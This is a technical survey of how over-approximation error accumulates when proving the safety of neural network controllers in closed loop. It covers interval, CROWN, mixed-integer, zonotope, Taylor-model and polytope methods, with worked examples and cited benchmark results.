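# Error accumulation and scaling limits in the closed-loop verification of neural network controllers

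## Verifying a neural network controller over many time steps

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in numbers that describe the system's current state, such as positions and speeds, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) or by having them imitate an existing controller, and can then test them in simulation. Closed-loop verification goes further and aims to prove mathematically that the controlled system behaves acceptably from every starting state in a given set, over a stated length of time.

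*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such problems from a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. In one of them, a car follows another car that suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The follower starts between positions 10 and 11 at a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the leader starts between positions 90 and 110 at a speed between 32 and 32.2. The task is to prove that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below a safe distance of 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The network is tiny, but it runs 50 times in those 5 seconds, and each output changes the speeds and distances that become its next input.

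### The closed loop and its reachable sets

The physical system under control is the plant, and equations describe how its state changes. The controller, here a neural network N, reads the plant's state x and outputs a control input N(x). Together they form a closed loop, or neural feedback loop, in which each output affects the next input. In discrete time the loop is a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t)))

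Here f gives the plant's next state from its current state and the control input. Physical plants change continuously, so their equations usually give a rate of change instead of a next state. The simplest way to get the next state is forward Euler integration, which adds the rate times the step length to the current state. Many models also include bounded sensor noise or disturbances, so a single state has a set of possible successors. The argument below is the same with or without them.

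Write F(x) for f(x, N(x)), one full trip around the loop. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the loop can be in at time t, starting from anywhere in the initial set X₀. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define it by a recursion:

R(0) = X₀, R(t+1) = F(R(t))

where F of a set means F applied to every state in it. The horizon T is the number of steps that the guarantee covers.

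A reach-avoid specification consists of a goal set G, which the loop must reach, and unsafe sets A(t), which it must never enter. A specification can also have only a goal set or only unsafe sets. In one ARCH-COMP problem, the four state variables of a cart on a spring must all stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, so the unsafe set is everything outside that box. In another, a simple car model must get from a small starting box to a box around the origin within 10 seconds.

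### What an over-approximation can prove

Exact reachable sets are intractable for most of these loops, so tools compute an over-approximation S(t), a set that contains all of R(t) and usually more. Everett and colleagues count the specification as verified when S(t) does not intersect A(t) at any step and S(T) lies inside G. Since S(t) contains every reachable state, a property that holds for all of S(t) also holds at least for the model of the loop. A method is sound if its "verified" answers are always true of the model.

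An overlap between S(t) and the unsafe set does not imply that the system is unsafe, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop*. The result is inconclusive because the overlapping states may be truly reachable or may be part of the excess. For reach specifications, Akinwande and colleagues define the property so that each starting state may reach the goal at its own time, but their test requires the whole set S(t) to be inside the goal at one step. A loop whose trajectories pass through the goal at different times could therefore satisfy the property and still fail the test, even if the computed sets were exact.

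Tools therefore usually look for violations by simulation. A simulated run that enters the unsafe set suggests a real failure, but runs that avoid it prove little, because sampling can miss reachable states. CORA, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, since ordinary simulation is not sound either. The violation is certain if the over-approximation computed around that run lies entirely inside the unsafe set, but an overlap alone does not prove it.

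### Bounding a single network

Most of the techniques for computing S(t) come from work on networks in isolation, often image classifiers. That work addresses open-loop verification, which means proving that the output has a given property for every input in some set. A small example from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) is enough to compare the main methods. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−2, 2]. Two hidden neurons compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂, and each applies a ReLU, max(z, 0), to give a₁ and a₂. The output is y = −a₁ − a₂, and the task is to prove that y > −5. This is true because z₂ = −z₁, so at most one neuron is active at a time and y never drops below −4.

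**Interval bounds.** The method that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) represents each interval by a midpoint μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps μ to Wμ + b and r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. An increasing function such as ReLU is applied directly to the two limits. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. In the example, z₁ and z₂ each lie in [−4, 4], so a₁ and a₂ each lie in [0, 4], and y lies in [−8, 0]. These limits are sound but useless here, since −8 is below −5. The lower limit is too low because the interval calculation allows a₁ = a₂ = 4, which no input can produce.

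**Linear bound propagation.** A tighter approach bounds the output by linear functions of the input, so that relations like z₂ = −z₁ can survive. The standard method is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Take one ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0, so no approximation is necessary. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and CROWN traps it between two lines:

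αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues choose 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each neuron by one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. The result is one linear function of the input that bounds the output from below and another that bounds it from above.

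In the example, l = −4 and u = 4, so the upper line is z/2 + 2. Both neurons have weight −1 in y, so a lower bound on y uses their upper lines: y ≥ −(z₁/2 + 2) − (z₂/2 + 2) = −(z₁ + z₂)/2 − 4. Since z₁ + z₂ = 0, this gives y ≥ −4, which proves the property. The bound is exact only because the example is so symmetrical, and in general some slack remains. The amount of computation grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Zhang and colleagues report certified bounds for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid, which are common in controllers.

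**Mixed-integer encoding.** A ReLU network can also be written down exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and link its input z to its output a by linear constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces a = 0, and setting d = 1 forces a = z. A solver then searches over the combinations of d values. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which makes the method complete, unlike interval bounds or CROWN. However, k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete. Tjeng and colleagues still verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those neurons were stable over the small input sets and needed no d.

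**Branch-and-bound.** If a quickly computed bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each piece. Bunel and colleagues describe splitting either the input set or an unstable neuron, which is fixed as active in one branch and inactive in the other. The algorithm discards any piece whose bound proves the property, stops if it finds a counterexample, and splits whatever is left. In the example, halving the range of x₁ improves the interval bound on y from −8 to −6 in each half. Halving the range of x₂ as well gives four boxes, each with a bound of −4, which completes the proof without any linear functions. Splitting the input set works well for networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting neurons works better for larger inputs, such as images.

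The strongest current verifiers combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for single networks, runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search, tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent, and uses mixed-integer solving for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition's scoring reflects how much the field values soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

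### What changes in a loop

A guarantee over T steps is a claim about F applied T times in a row. For the car-following problem, that means chaining 50 copies of a 100-neuron network, or 5,000 neurons in total, with the plant's equations between consecutive copies. This is small compared with image classifiers, but the size of the chain is only part of the difficulty.

In open-loop verification, the specification fixes the input set, which can be very small. In a loop, it fixes the input set only for the first step. The usual procedure sets S(0) = X₀ and then takes concrete steps, each of which uses S(t) alone to compute a set S(t+1) that contains F(S(t)). If R(t) is inside S(t), then R(t+1) = F(R(t)) is inside F(S(t)) and so inside S(t+1), which keeps the procedure sound over any horizon. Tightness is not preserved in this way, because the next step treats the excess in S(t) as input just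 like the states that the loop can really reach.

That excess also loosens the next network bound. For an unstable ReLU with z in [−r, r], CROWN's upper line lies r/2 above the true function at z = 0, so doubling the range doubles the gap. The excess can also make a stable neuron unstable. If a neuron's true input range is [0.1, 0.9], its linear bounds are exact. Adding 0.2 of slack on each side widens the range to [−0.1, 1.1], so the linear bounds are no longer exact, and a mixed-integer encoding needs one more 0-or-1 variable. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes that "conservatism about NN outputs compounds as time advances". He compared six algorithms on a double integrator, a plant whose control input is its acceleration, and the bounds from all six loosened over time.

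Apart from loose bounds on the network itself, error has four main sources. The first is the wrapping effect, which occurs when a tool encloses the state set in a simple shape such as a box at every step and so includes states outside the true set. The second is dependency loss, which occurs when a tool treats the control input and the state as though they could vary independently and so includes pairs that the controller never produces. Third, the dynamics can amplify existing error, since a plant that drives nearby states apart stretches the excess along with the true set. The fourth source is the treatment of time. A tool must either bound the plant's continuous motion between control updates or replace it with discrete steps, in which case the proof covers only the discrete model.

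## How enclosing the state set at every step adds error

Even without a neural network, the wrapping effect appears in a plant that only rotates its state. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. The initial set is the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is the same square rotated so that its corners lie on the axes, √2 from the origin. A tool that stores sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes needs a box that runs from −√2 to √2 in each variable, which has twice the area of the original square.

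The loss from one step is modest, but it compounds because the next step starts from the box. The tool rotates the whole box, including the corners that the plant cannot reach, and encloses the result in a new box that is wider by another factor of √2. After 20 steps the box is (√2)²⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as the original square and has about a million times its area. The plant has made two and a half turns by then, so the true set is exactly the original square.

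The tool uses the plant's exact equation and always computes the smallest possible box, so the only error comes from the box's shape, which loses the relation between the two variables. In the tilted square, the first variable can reach √2 only when the second is 0, but the box also contains the state where both equal √2. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, treat this wrapping effect as separate from the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic handles two occurrences of one variable as if they were unrelated. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, counts wrapping as a special form of dependence, but the classification does not affect how much the box grows.

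Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval analysis, first observed the effect in 1965 while computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. His standard example was also a rotation. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, gives a version that starts from a single point and repeatedly multiplies a complex number by (1 + i)/√2, which rotates it by 45 degrees. A computer cannot store 1/√2 exactly, so the result carries a tiny interval of rounding error, which grows by a factor of √2 at each step. Over 100 steps it grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, enough to move an error from the sixteenth digit to the first.

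Encoding the network exactly does not remove the problem either. In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) encode ReLU controllers exactly, using mixed-integer programming, and still find that error builds up quickly when they enclose the state set in a box after each concrete step. They also approximate the plant's nonlinear equations, which adds some error. They measure the error by dividing the volume of the computed boxes by the volume of the smallest boxes around a million simulated states. Both volumes are of boxes, so the ratio excludes the excess volume that any single box would have and measures the error that accumulates.

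### Smaller steps make it worse

Shorter time steps might seem to help, since a square that turns less sticks out less. For a turn of θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the box grows by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, which is close to 1 when θ is small. However, a full turn then takes more steps. With N equal steps, the box grows over one turn by

(cos θ + sin θ)ᴺ, where θ = 2π/N

Eight steps of 45 degrees inflate the box 16-fold. Sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees inflate it 72-fold, and 100 steps inflate it 366-fold. For small θ the factor per step is about 1 + θ, so the total tends to e^(2π), or about 535. A second turn multiplies the width by another 535. (Four steps of 90 degrees cause no growth at all, because the square lands on itself each time, but few plants are so obliging.)

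The same limit applies to an undamped spring, whose position and speed trace an ellipse instead of a circle. Changing the units turns the ellipse into a circle, and this rescaling does not affect how fast boxes grow in the long run. If a tool follows such a spring in fine time steps and computes a new box at each step, the boxes therefore grow by a factor of nearly 535 per oscillation.

### The growth rate for any linear map

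Rotation is one case of a general rule. Take a linear loop x(t+1) = Ax(t) + b and a box with centre c and half-widths r. As with interval bounds on a network's linear layer, the smallest box around the next set has centre Ac + b and half-widths |A|r, where |A| holds the absolute values of A's entries. After t steps:

- the computed box has half-widths |A|ᵗr
- the smallest box around the true set has half-widths |Aᵗ|r

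Positive and negative terms can cancel in Aᵗ but not in |A|ᵗ, which has no negative terms. The long-run growth factor per step is the spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. It is ρ(A) for the true set and ρ(|A|), which is never smaller, for the boxes. For a rotation by an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, ρ(A) = 1 and ρ(|A|) = cos α + sin α, as Neumaier derives. If A has no negative entries, then |A| = A and the boxes grow no faster than the true set.

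A linear loop with state matrix A is stable if the spectral radius ρ(A) is below 1, but bounds computed by enclosing the state set in an axis-aligned box at every step can still diverge. Suppose A is a 45-degree rotation scaled by 0.9. Over 20 steps, the true set shrinks to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its original size, while the boxes grow by a factor of 0.9√2 ≈ 1.27 per step, or about 124 in total. With this rotation, the boxes shrink only if the loop contracts the state by more than 29% per step.

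This matters for neural feedback loops because a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant wherever no neuron switches between active and inactive. If the plant is linear too, the loop obeys the rule in that region, with a matrix A that combines plant and controller. Suppose the plant is a double integrator, with position p and speed v, and the network behaves locally like the control input u = −0.5p − v. With a time step of 1, the loop becomes

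p(t+1) = 0.75p(t) + 0.5v(t), v(t+1) = −0.5p(t)

The determinant is 0.25, so the true set loses three quarters of its area at every step, and ρ(A) is 0.5, so the controller steers every state to the origin. But ρ(|A|) is 1. If a box has half-widths 2 and 1, the smallest box containing its image has half-widths 0.75·2 + 0.5·1 = 2 and 0.5·2 = 1. The computed bounds therefore never shrink, even though the tool uses the controller's exact response to each state.

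### What extra dimensions do

If the plant has several independent pairs of variables, each rotating by 45 degrees per step, every width still grows by a factor of √2 per step, so a safety limit on one variable is no harder to prove than with one pair. But the box's area doubles in each plane, so with three planes (six state variables) its volume grows by a factor of 8 at every step. After 20 steps, the box has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times the volume of the true set.

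Mixing the variables also widens the boxes. For example, one four-dimensional rotation has a matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½. The absolute values in each row sum to 2, so every width of a cube doubles at each step. In n dimensions, the worst rotations widen a box by a factor of √n per step.

### Boxes that turn with the plant

The parallelepiped method tries to reduce this error by letting the box turn. A tool stores the set as a centre plus a matrix M times a box, and replaces M with AM at each step. For a linear plant, this is exact except for small errors such as rounding. The tool multiplies these errors by the inverse of the new M to fit them inside the new parallelepiped.

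Neher and colleagues explain why that usually fails eventually. If the eigenvalues of A differ in size, repeated multiplication turns the columns of M towards the same direction. The parallelepiped becomes very thin, the entries of M's inverse become huge, and small errors produce long spikes at the corners. Rudolf Lohner's QR method avoids this by enclosing each parallelepiped in a rotated box aligned with its longest edge. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so its entries stay small. But the rotated box still includes some excess, and because it is convex, it cannot follow the inner curve when a nonlinear plant bends the state set into a crescent.

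### Zonotopes and the cost of keeping them small

A zonotope allows more vectors than a parallelepiped does. It is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with each weight β between −1 and 1

A square is a zonotope with two vectors. A tool applies the linear map A by multiplying the centre and each vector by A, so the rotating square stays exact at every step. It adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of vectors, which is also exact.

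A zonotope's list of vectors grows when disturbances enter at every step. Suppose a disturbance shifts each variable of the rotating plant by up to δ per step. A disturbance from k steps ago has since rotated k times, so it reaches up to δ along each axis if k is even and √2δ if k is odd. Over 20 steps these disturbances add up to 10δ + 10√2δ, so the true half-width is about 1 + 24δ. Boxes give a half-width of 1,024 + 2,470δ. A zonotope gives the exact answer but needs 42 vectors, two for the original square and two for each step.

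Neural network controllers add vectors to the zonotope at every step, much as disturbances do. A network is not linear, so a zonotope tool replaces it with a linear function plus an error interval for each control input. Each interval becomes a new vector, and some methods also add one for every unstable neuron. To limit the number of vectors, tools cap the order, which is the number of vectors divided by the number of state variables. When the order exceeds the cap, a common reduction keeps the longest vectors and encloses the rest in a box. The box's half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the enclosed vectors' entries for that axis.

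This box causes wrapping, as any other box does. If the tool keeps the two original vectors in the example and boxes all the disturbances at each step, the enclosure's half-width is 1 + 2,470δ. The original square stays exact, but the disturbance term is as loose as with plain boxes. Wrapping adds less error when the tool reduces the order less often. Boxing everything after every 22.5-degree turn gives the 72-fold growth above, while boxing after every second turn gives only the 16-fold growth. A higher cap on the order therefore reduces wrapping but takes more computing time.

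Neumaier judged zonotopes the most promising technique known in 2002 for reducing wrapping. Plain zonotopes are convex, but later variants need not be. Polynomial zonotopes multiply weights together to give curved sets, and hybrid zonotopes add two-valued weights to represent unions of separate pieces.

### Taylor models still wrap their remainder

A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. For example, eˣ for x between −ln 2 and ln 2 lies in 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. The polynomial captures how the state variables depend on one another, and its range can be curved.

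Neher and colleagues work through a small nonlinear plant in which u changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u². They write the initial state as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, with a and b between −0.05 and 0.05. After a step of 0.1, rounding the remainder outward,

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.00006, 0.00008]

The polynomial part of u spans about 0.11, so the remainder is about a thousandth of the total width. After the second step the remainder has roughly doubled, because that step adds its own error to the error carried over from the first. Over longer runs, the remainders in this simple version of the method often grow exponentially until the method breaks down.

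For a linear plant, each step multiplies the polynomial's coefficients by A exactly, but the remainder is an ordinary box, so the |A| rule applies again and its half-widths are multiplied by |A|. Neumaier gives an example where the rows of A are (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). The eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so real differences between trajectories about double at each step. Both rows of |A| sum to 10, so the remainder grows tenfold at each step. After fifteen steps, the real differences have grown by a factor of about 33,000 and the remainder by a factor of 10¹⁵.

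Neumaier was answering the physicist Martin Berz, whose group had popularised Taylor models. Berz held that these models practically eliminate wrapping, a claim Neumaier called unfounded. Berz's group had, however, enclosed the path of an asteroid over 10 years with only moderate wrapping. Neumaier attributed this success to the curved sets and to an extra technique, shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial just enough to absorb the remainder and then resets the remainder to zero. In an example from Neher and colleagues, one of two components is 2 + 4a + 0.5a² + [−0.2, 0.2], and shrink wrapping removes the interval by multiplying the non-constant terms by 89/80.

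Shrink wrapping has the same weakness as the parallelepiped method, because it also inverts the matrix of linear coefficients. Berz and Kyoko Makino later added preconditioning, which keeps that matrix well-conditioned, much as Lohner's QR method does. Verisig 2.0, a 2021 tool for neural network controllers, uses Taylor models with preconditioning.

The polynomials also take a lot of computation. With n variables and degree d, each one has up to (n+d)!/(n!d!) coefficients, so a cubic can have 84 in six variables and 455 in twelve. Neumaier reports a tuned comparison on the asteroid problem in which the Taylor model program overestimated about a thousandth as much per revolution as Lohner's program but took about 60 times as much computing time.

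### Polytopes with fixed and adapted facets

Another option is to keep flat sides but use more of them. A polytope is a bounded set of points x that satisfy Cx ≤ d. Each row of C gives the direction in which one facet (flat side) faces, and the matching entry of d, the offset, sets how far out that facet lies. For a template polytope, the tool chooses the directions first and then computes each offset as the largest value that the enclosed set reaches in that direction. A box is the template polytope with two opposite directions per variable.

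Bounding the set in more directions reduces wrapping but does not eliminate it. For the slowly rotating plant, a regular polygon with m sides grows by a factor of e^(2π·tan(π/m)) over one full turn. The factor is 535 for a square, 13.5 for an octagon, 3.5 for 16 sides and 1.9 for 32. These figures are for two variables. With six variables, a box has 12 facets, and adding the diagonal directions for every pair of variables brings the total to 72.

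Far fewer directions are needed if they can change over time. The rotating square needs only its own four facets if they turn with it. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, apply this idea to linear plants with ReLU controllers. They divide the error into shape mismatch, which comes from facets that point the wrong way, and propagation error, which comes from loose bounds on the loop. For the wrapping effect, they cite Neumaier's chapter in *Validation Numerics* (1993), part of the older interval literature.

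Their rule for choosing facets works through the network layer by layer:

- A linear layer y = Wx + b turns the directions C into CW†, where W† is the inverse of W, or its closest substitute (the pseudoinverse) if W has no inverse.
- If the layer has more outputs than inputs, its image is flat, and extra pairs of facets hold it in place from both sides. The result is exact.
- If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, an exact answer could take doubly exponential time, so CW† serves as an approximation.
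- A ReLU layer adds one facet per neuron, because its outputs cannot be negative.

The method computes one list of directions for the plant's own motion and another for the effect of the control input. It then joins the lists and removes near-duplicates (directions with a cosine similarity above 0.98).

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on two loops whose networks imitate a controller that plans ahead by optimization. The first is a double integrator with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The second is a quadrotor drone with six state variables and hidden layers of 32 neurons, which they followed for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds. For comparison they ran ReachLP, the tool of Everett and colleagues, which bounds the network with CROWN and splits the starting set either uniformly or where simulations suggest it will help most. They also ran their own earlier tool, ReachLipBnB, which limits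 how fast the loop's output can change. The run times in seconds were:

| Loop | Adaptive polytopes | ReachLP, guided splits | ReachLP, uniform splits | ReachLipBnB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double integrator | 9.96 | 1.08 | 5.95 | 2.45 |
| Quadrotor | 214 | 18.8 | timed out after 27 hours | 2,170 |

On the double integrator, the adaptive sets were considerably tighter than the others, especially at later steps. On the quadrotor, they were still tight after 12 steps in the two variables the paper plots. The extra facets account for part of the computation. The method solved 426 optimization problems for the quadrotor, about 36 per step, compared with 12 per step for ReachLP.

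Better-aimed facets only partly explain this tightness. Entesari and Fazlyab also compute every offset from the original starting set, through all the steps at once, so the excess in one polytope never enters the next. Boxes computed this way would not compound error either, although each would still fit its own set loosely. The experiments do not separate the two contributions, so they do not show how well adaptive facets would control wrapping in a method that takes concrete steps, computing each set from the one before.

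The quadrotor's starting set was also very small, with three of its six widths equal to 0.0002. The method tightens its offsets by splitting this set into smaller boxes, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Entesari and Fazlyab say this growth is the likely obstacle in higher dimensions.

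## Losing the link between the controller's output and the plant's state

Dependency loss discards the relation between the state and the control input. Unlike wrapping, which discards relations between state variables, it can ruin an analysis that has only one state variable. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the network computes exactly u = −0.5x. Every step halves the state, so an initial set of [−1, 1] shrinks to about ±0.001 in 10 steps. A tool that stores only ranges computes x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], both of which are exact, and adds them to get [−1.5, 1.5]. Its set grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and is about 58 times as wide as the original after 10 steps.

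The excess comes from pairs that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5, since the controller always outputs −0.5 at x = 1. The calculation would give the same bounds for u = 0.5x, a controller that pushes the state outward, so ranges alone are not enough to distinguish stabilising from destabilising feedback. Stronger feedback also widens the computed bounds. If u = −kx with k > 0, each step multiplies the true width by |1 − k| and the computed width by 1 + k. When k = 1, the controller brings every state to 0 in one step, but the computed set doubles in width.

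*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) states that passing the network's full output range to the plant essentially treats the controller as an adversary. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect on a nonlinear plant with two state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. With ranges alone, the computed sets grew out of control within 25 control steps. By keeping an approximate formula for the controller, the paper proves that the loop reaches its goal after 35 steps.

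An approximate formula for the controller's output also works. Suppose the formula is u = −0.5x + e, where e lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If the tool substitutes this into the plant's equation before computing ranges, it gets x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e. A half-width of r becomes 0.5r + 0.05, so a half-width of 1 shrinks to 0.55, then 0.325, and approaches 0.1. More generally, if the loop shrinks the state by a factor a below 1 at each step and the error is at most ε in size, the bound approaches ε/(1 − a). The tool can also recompute the network's bounds on each smaller set, which usually reduces ε.

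### Linear bounds in a linear plant

Reach-LP applies this substitution to plants of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, first run CROWN on the current set S(t) to get linear bounds on each control input. They then find how far the next set can extend in the direction a of each facet. A control input with a positive coefficient in aB pushes the state furthest at its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient does so at its lower bound. Write Kx + k for the bounds chosen in this way. The facet's offset is then

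max over x in S(t) of a(A + BK)x + a(Bk + c)

This is a linear program if S(t) is a polytope. The matrices A and BK are added before the maximisation, so the plant's motion and the controller's correction can cancel.

For the double integrator from the discussion of wrapping, with u = −0.5p − v, wrapping alone keeps the boxes from shrinking. If the tool also loses the link between the controller's output and the plant's state, the matrix that multiplies the half-widths changes from |A + BK| to |A| + |BK|. Its spectral radius rises from 1 to about 2.57, so the boxes grow by that factor at every step.

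Reach-SDP, which Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2020, also keeps the link within one step. It describes the neurons by quadratic constraints and solves a semidefinite program, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimization. Everett and colleagues compared it with Reach-LP on a double integrator whose controller had two hidden layers of 5 neurons. They measured error as the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. Reach-SDP took 20.31 seconds and had an error of 206, while Reach-LP took 0.63 seconds and had an error of 848. Reach-SDP was tight enough to prove the five-step specification, but Reach-LP proved it only after they split the initial set. The difference in time grows with network depth. With 10 hidden layers, Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than 0.75.

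Reach-LP solves one linear program per facet, so its running time is proportional to the number of facets. Within a step, it keeps the linear part of the controller's response and treats the gap between the upper and lower bounds as a free disturbance. After the step, it keeps only the facets' offsets. Limits on the control input also complicate the calculation, because clipping a linear bound makes it nonlinear. Reach-LP caps the upper bound at the maximum command and the lower bound at the minimum, and raises an error if the opposite limit applies to either bound.

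### Embedding systems for nonlinear plants

A nonlinear plant has no fixed matrix A to combine with the controller's slopes, so interval methods use inclusion functions. An inclusion function for g takes a box of inputs and returns a box containing every output g can produce from them. The tightness of the output box depends on how the formula for g is written. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for (x₁ + x₂)², which is exact. For the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it gives [−2, 4] because it treats the three terms as unrelated. The plant's equations can therefore cause dependency loss even without a network.

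*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses inclusion functions to build an embedding system, which has two variables for each of the plant's variables, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. Simulating this system once gives a box around the reachable set at every moment, without solving an optimization problem.

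To leave the box through the upper limit of variable i, a trajectory must cross the face on which variable i equals that limit. The speed of the limit therefore only has to account for states on that face. The authors compare three ways of bounding the network there:

- The global version uses the network's output range over the whole box.
- The hybrid version computes CROWN's linear bounds once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face.
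- The local version runs CROWN again for every face.

In the continuous counterpart of the opening example, x changes at the rate u = −0.5x and the box is [−r, r]. The global version considers the whole box, including x = −r, where u = 0.5r, so it lets the upper limit rise at that rate. The hybrid and local versions consider only x = r, where u = −0.5r, so the upper limit falls at the correct rate.

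For ReLU networks, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the local boxes lie inside the hybrid ones, which lie inside the global ones. In their test on a vehicle model with four state variables and a network with two layers of 100 neurons, the hybrid boxes were almost as small as the local ones and much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid and global versions call CROWN once per integration step, while the local version calls it once per state variable.

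Computing bounds face by face restores the link for only one variable at a time. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate x₂ + u and the controller computes u = −x₁ − x₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so x₁ changes at the rate −x₁. On the face x₁ = r₁, however, the hybrid version bounds x₂ above by r₂ and u by −r₁ + r₂, which gives an upper bound of −r₁ + 2r₂ on the rate. The upper limit on x₁ can then rise although every trajectory on that face moves inward. For linear plants, the coefficients of plant and controller can be added before taking any bounds, which removes x₂ in this example. The resulting boxes are provably never larger than the hybrid ones. With forward Euler integration and small enough steps, they are identical to those of Reach-LP.

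The interaction-aware paper extends this idea to nonlinear plants. Jafarpour and colleagues bound the plant's Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change with respect to each state variable and control input, and combine it with linear bounds on the network. If Jₓ and Jᵤ are the Jacobian's state and control-input parts, the combined coefficient is Jₓ + JᵤK, so first-order effects can cancel as they do in a linear plant. Curvature still adds error because it makes the entries of Jₓ and Jᵤ intervals instead of numbers. The result is also still a box, which doesn't capture relations between state variables. But the method needs little computation, and Jafarpour and colleagues ran it on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

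### Replacing the network with a polynomial

A linear formula is a poor fit if the controller's response curves over the current set. Huang and colleagues instead replace the network N with a polynomial P and an error ε such that N(x) is within ε of P(x) for every state in a box around the current set. They use Bernstein polynomials. For one input scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

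P(x) = Σ N(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The construction needs only the network's outputs at a grid of points, so it works for any mixture of activation functions.

ReachNN represents the state as a Taylor model and substitutes it into P, the polynomial that approximates the controller. The control input then becomes a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval, so the tool can combine it with the state without losing the polynomial part of their relation. ReachNN uses a box only as the region over which P has to fit the controller. A larger box increases the approximation error ε but preserves the polynomial relation between the control input and the state.

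Finding a valid ε takes the most computation. The tool divides the box into cells, compares N with P at the centre of each one, and adds an allowance for how much N and P can change within the cell. This allowance depends on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the network's output changes with its input. For n inputs, each with a range of width w, keeping the allowance below δ takes about Lw√n/δ cells along each input, or (Lw√n/δ)ⁿ cells in total.

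One of the paper's examples balances a pendulum on a cart. The network has four inputs with an initial width of 0.05, and its computed L is 874.5. An allowance of 0.01 would require 8,745 cells per input, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ in all. The error bound for this network became too large by the tenth step. A second network, trained to imitate the first while keeping L small, had an L of 14.7. This reduces the count to about 470 million cells, and the computed sets became much tighter.

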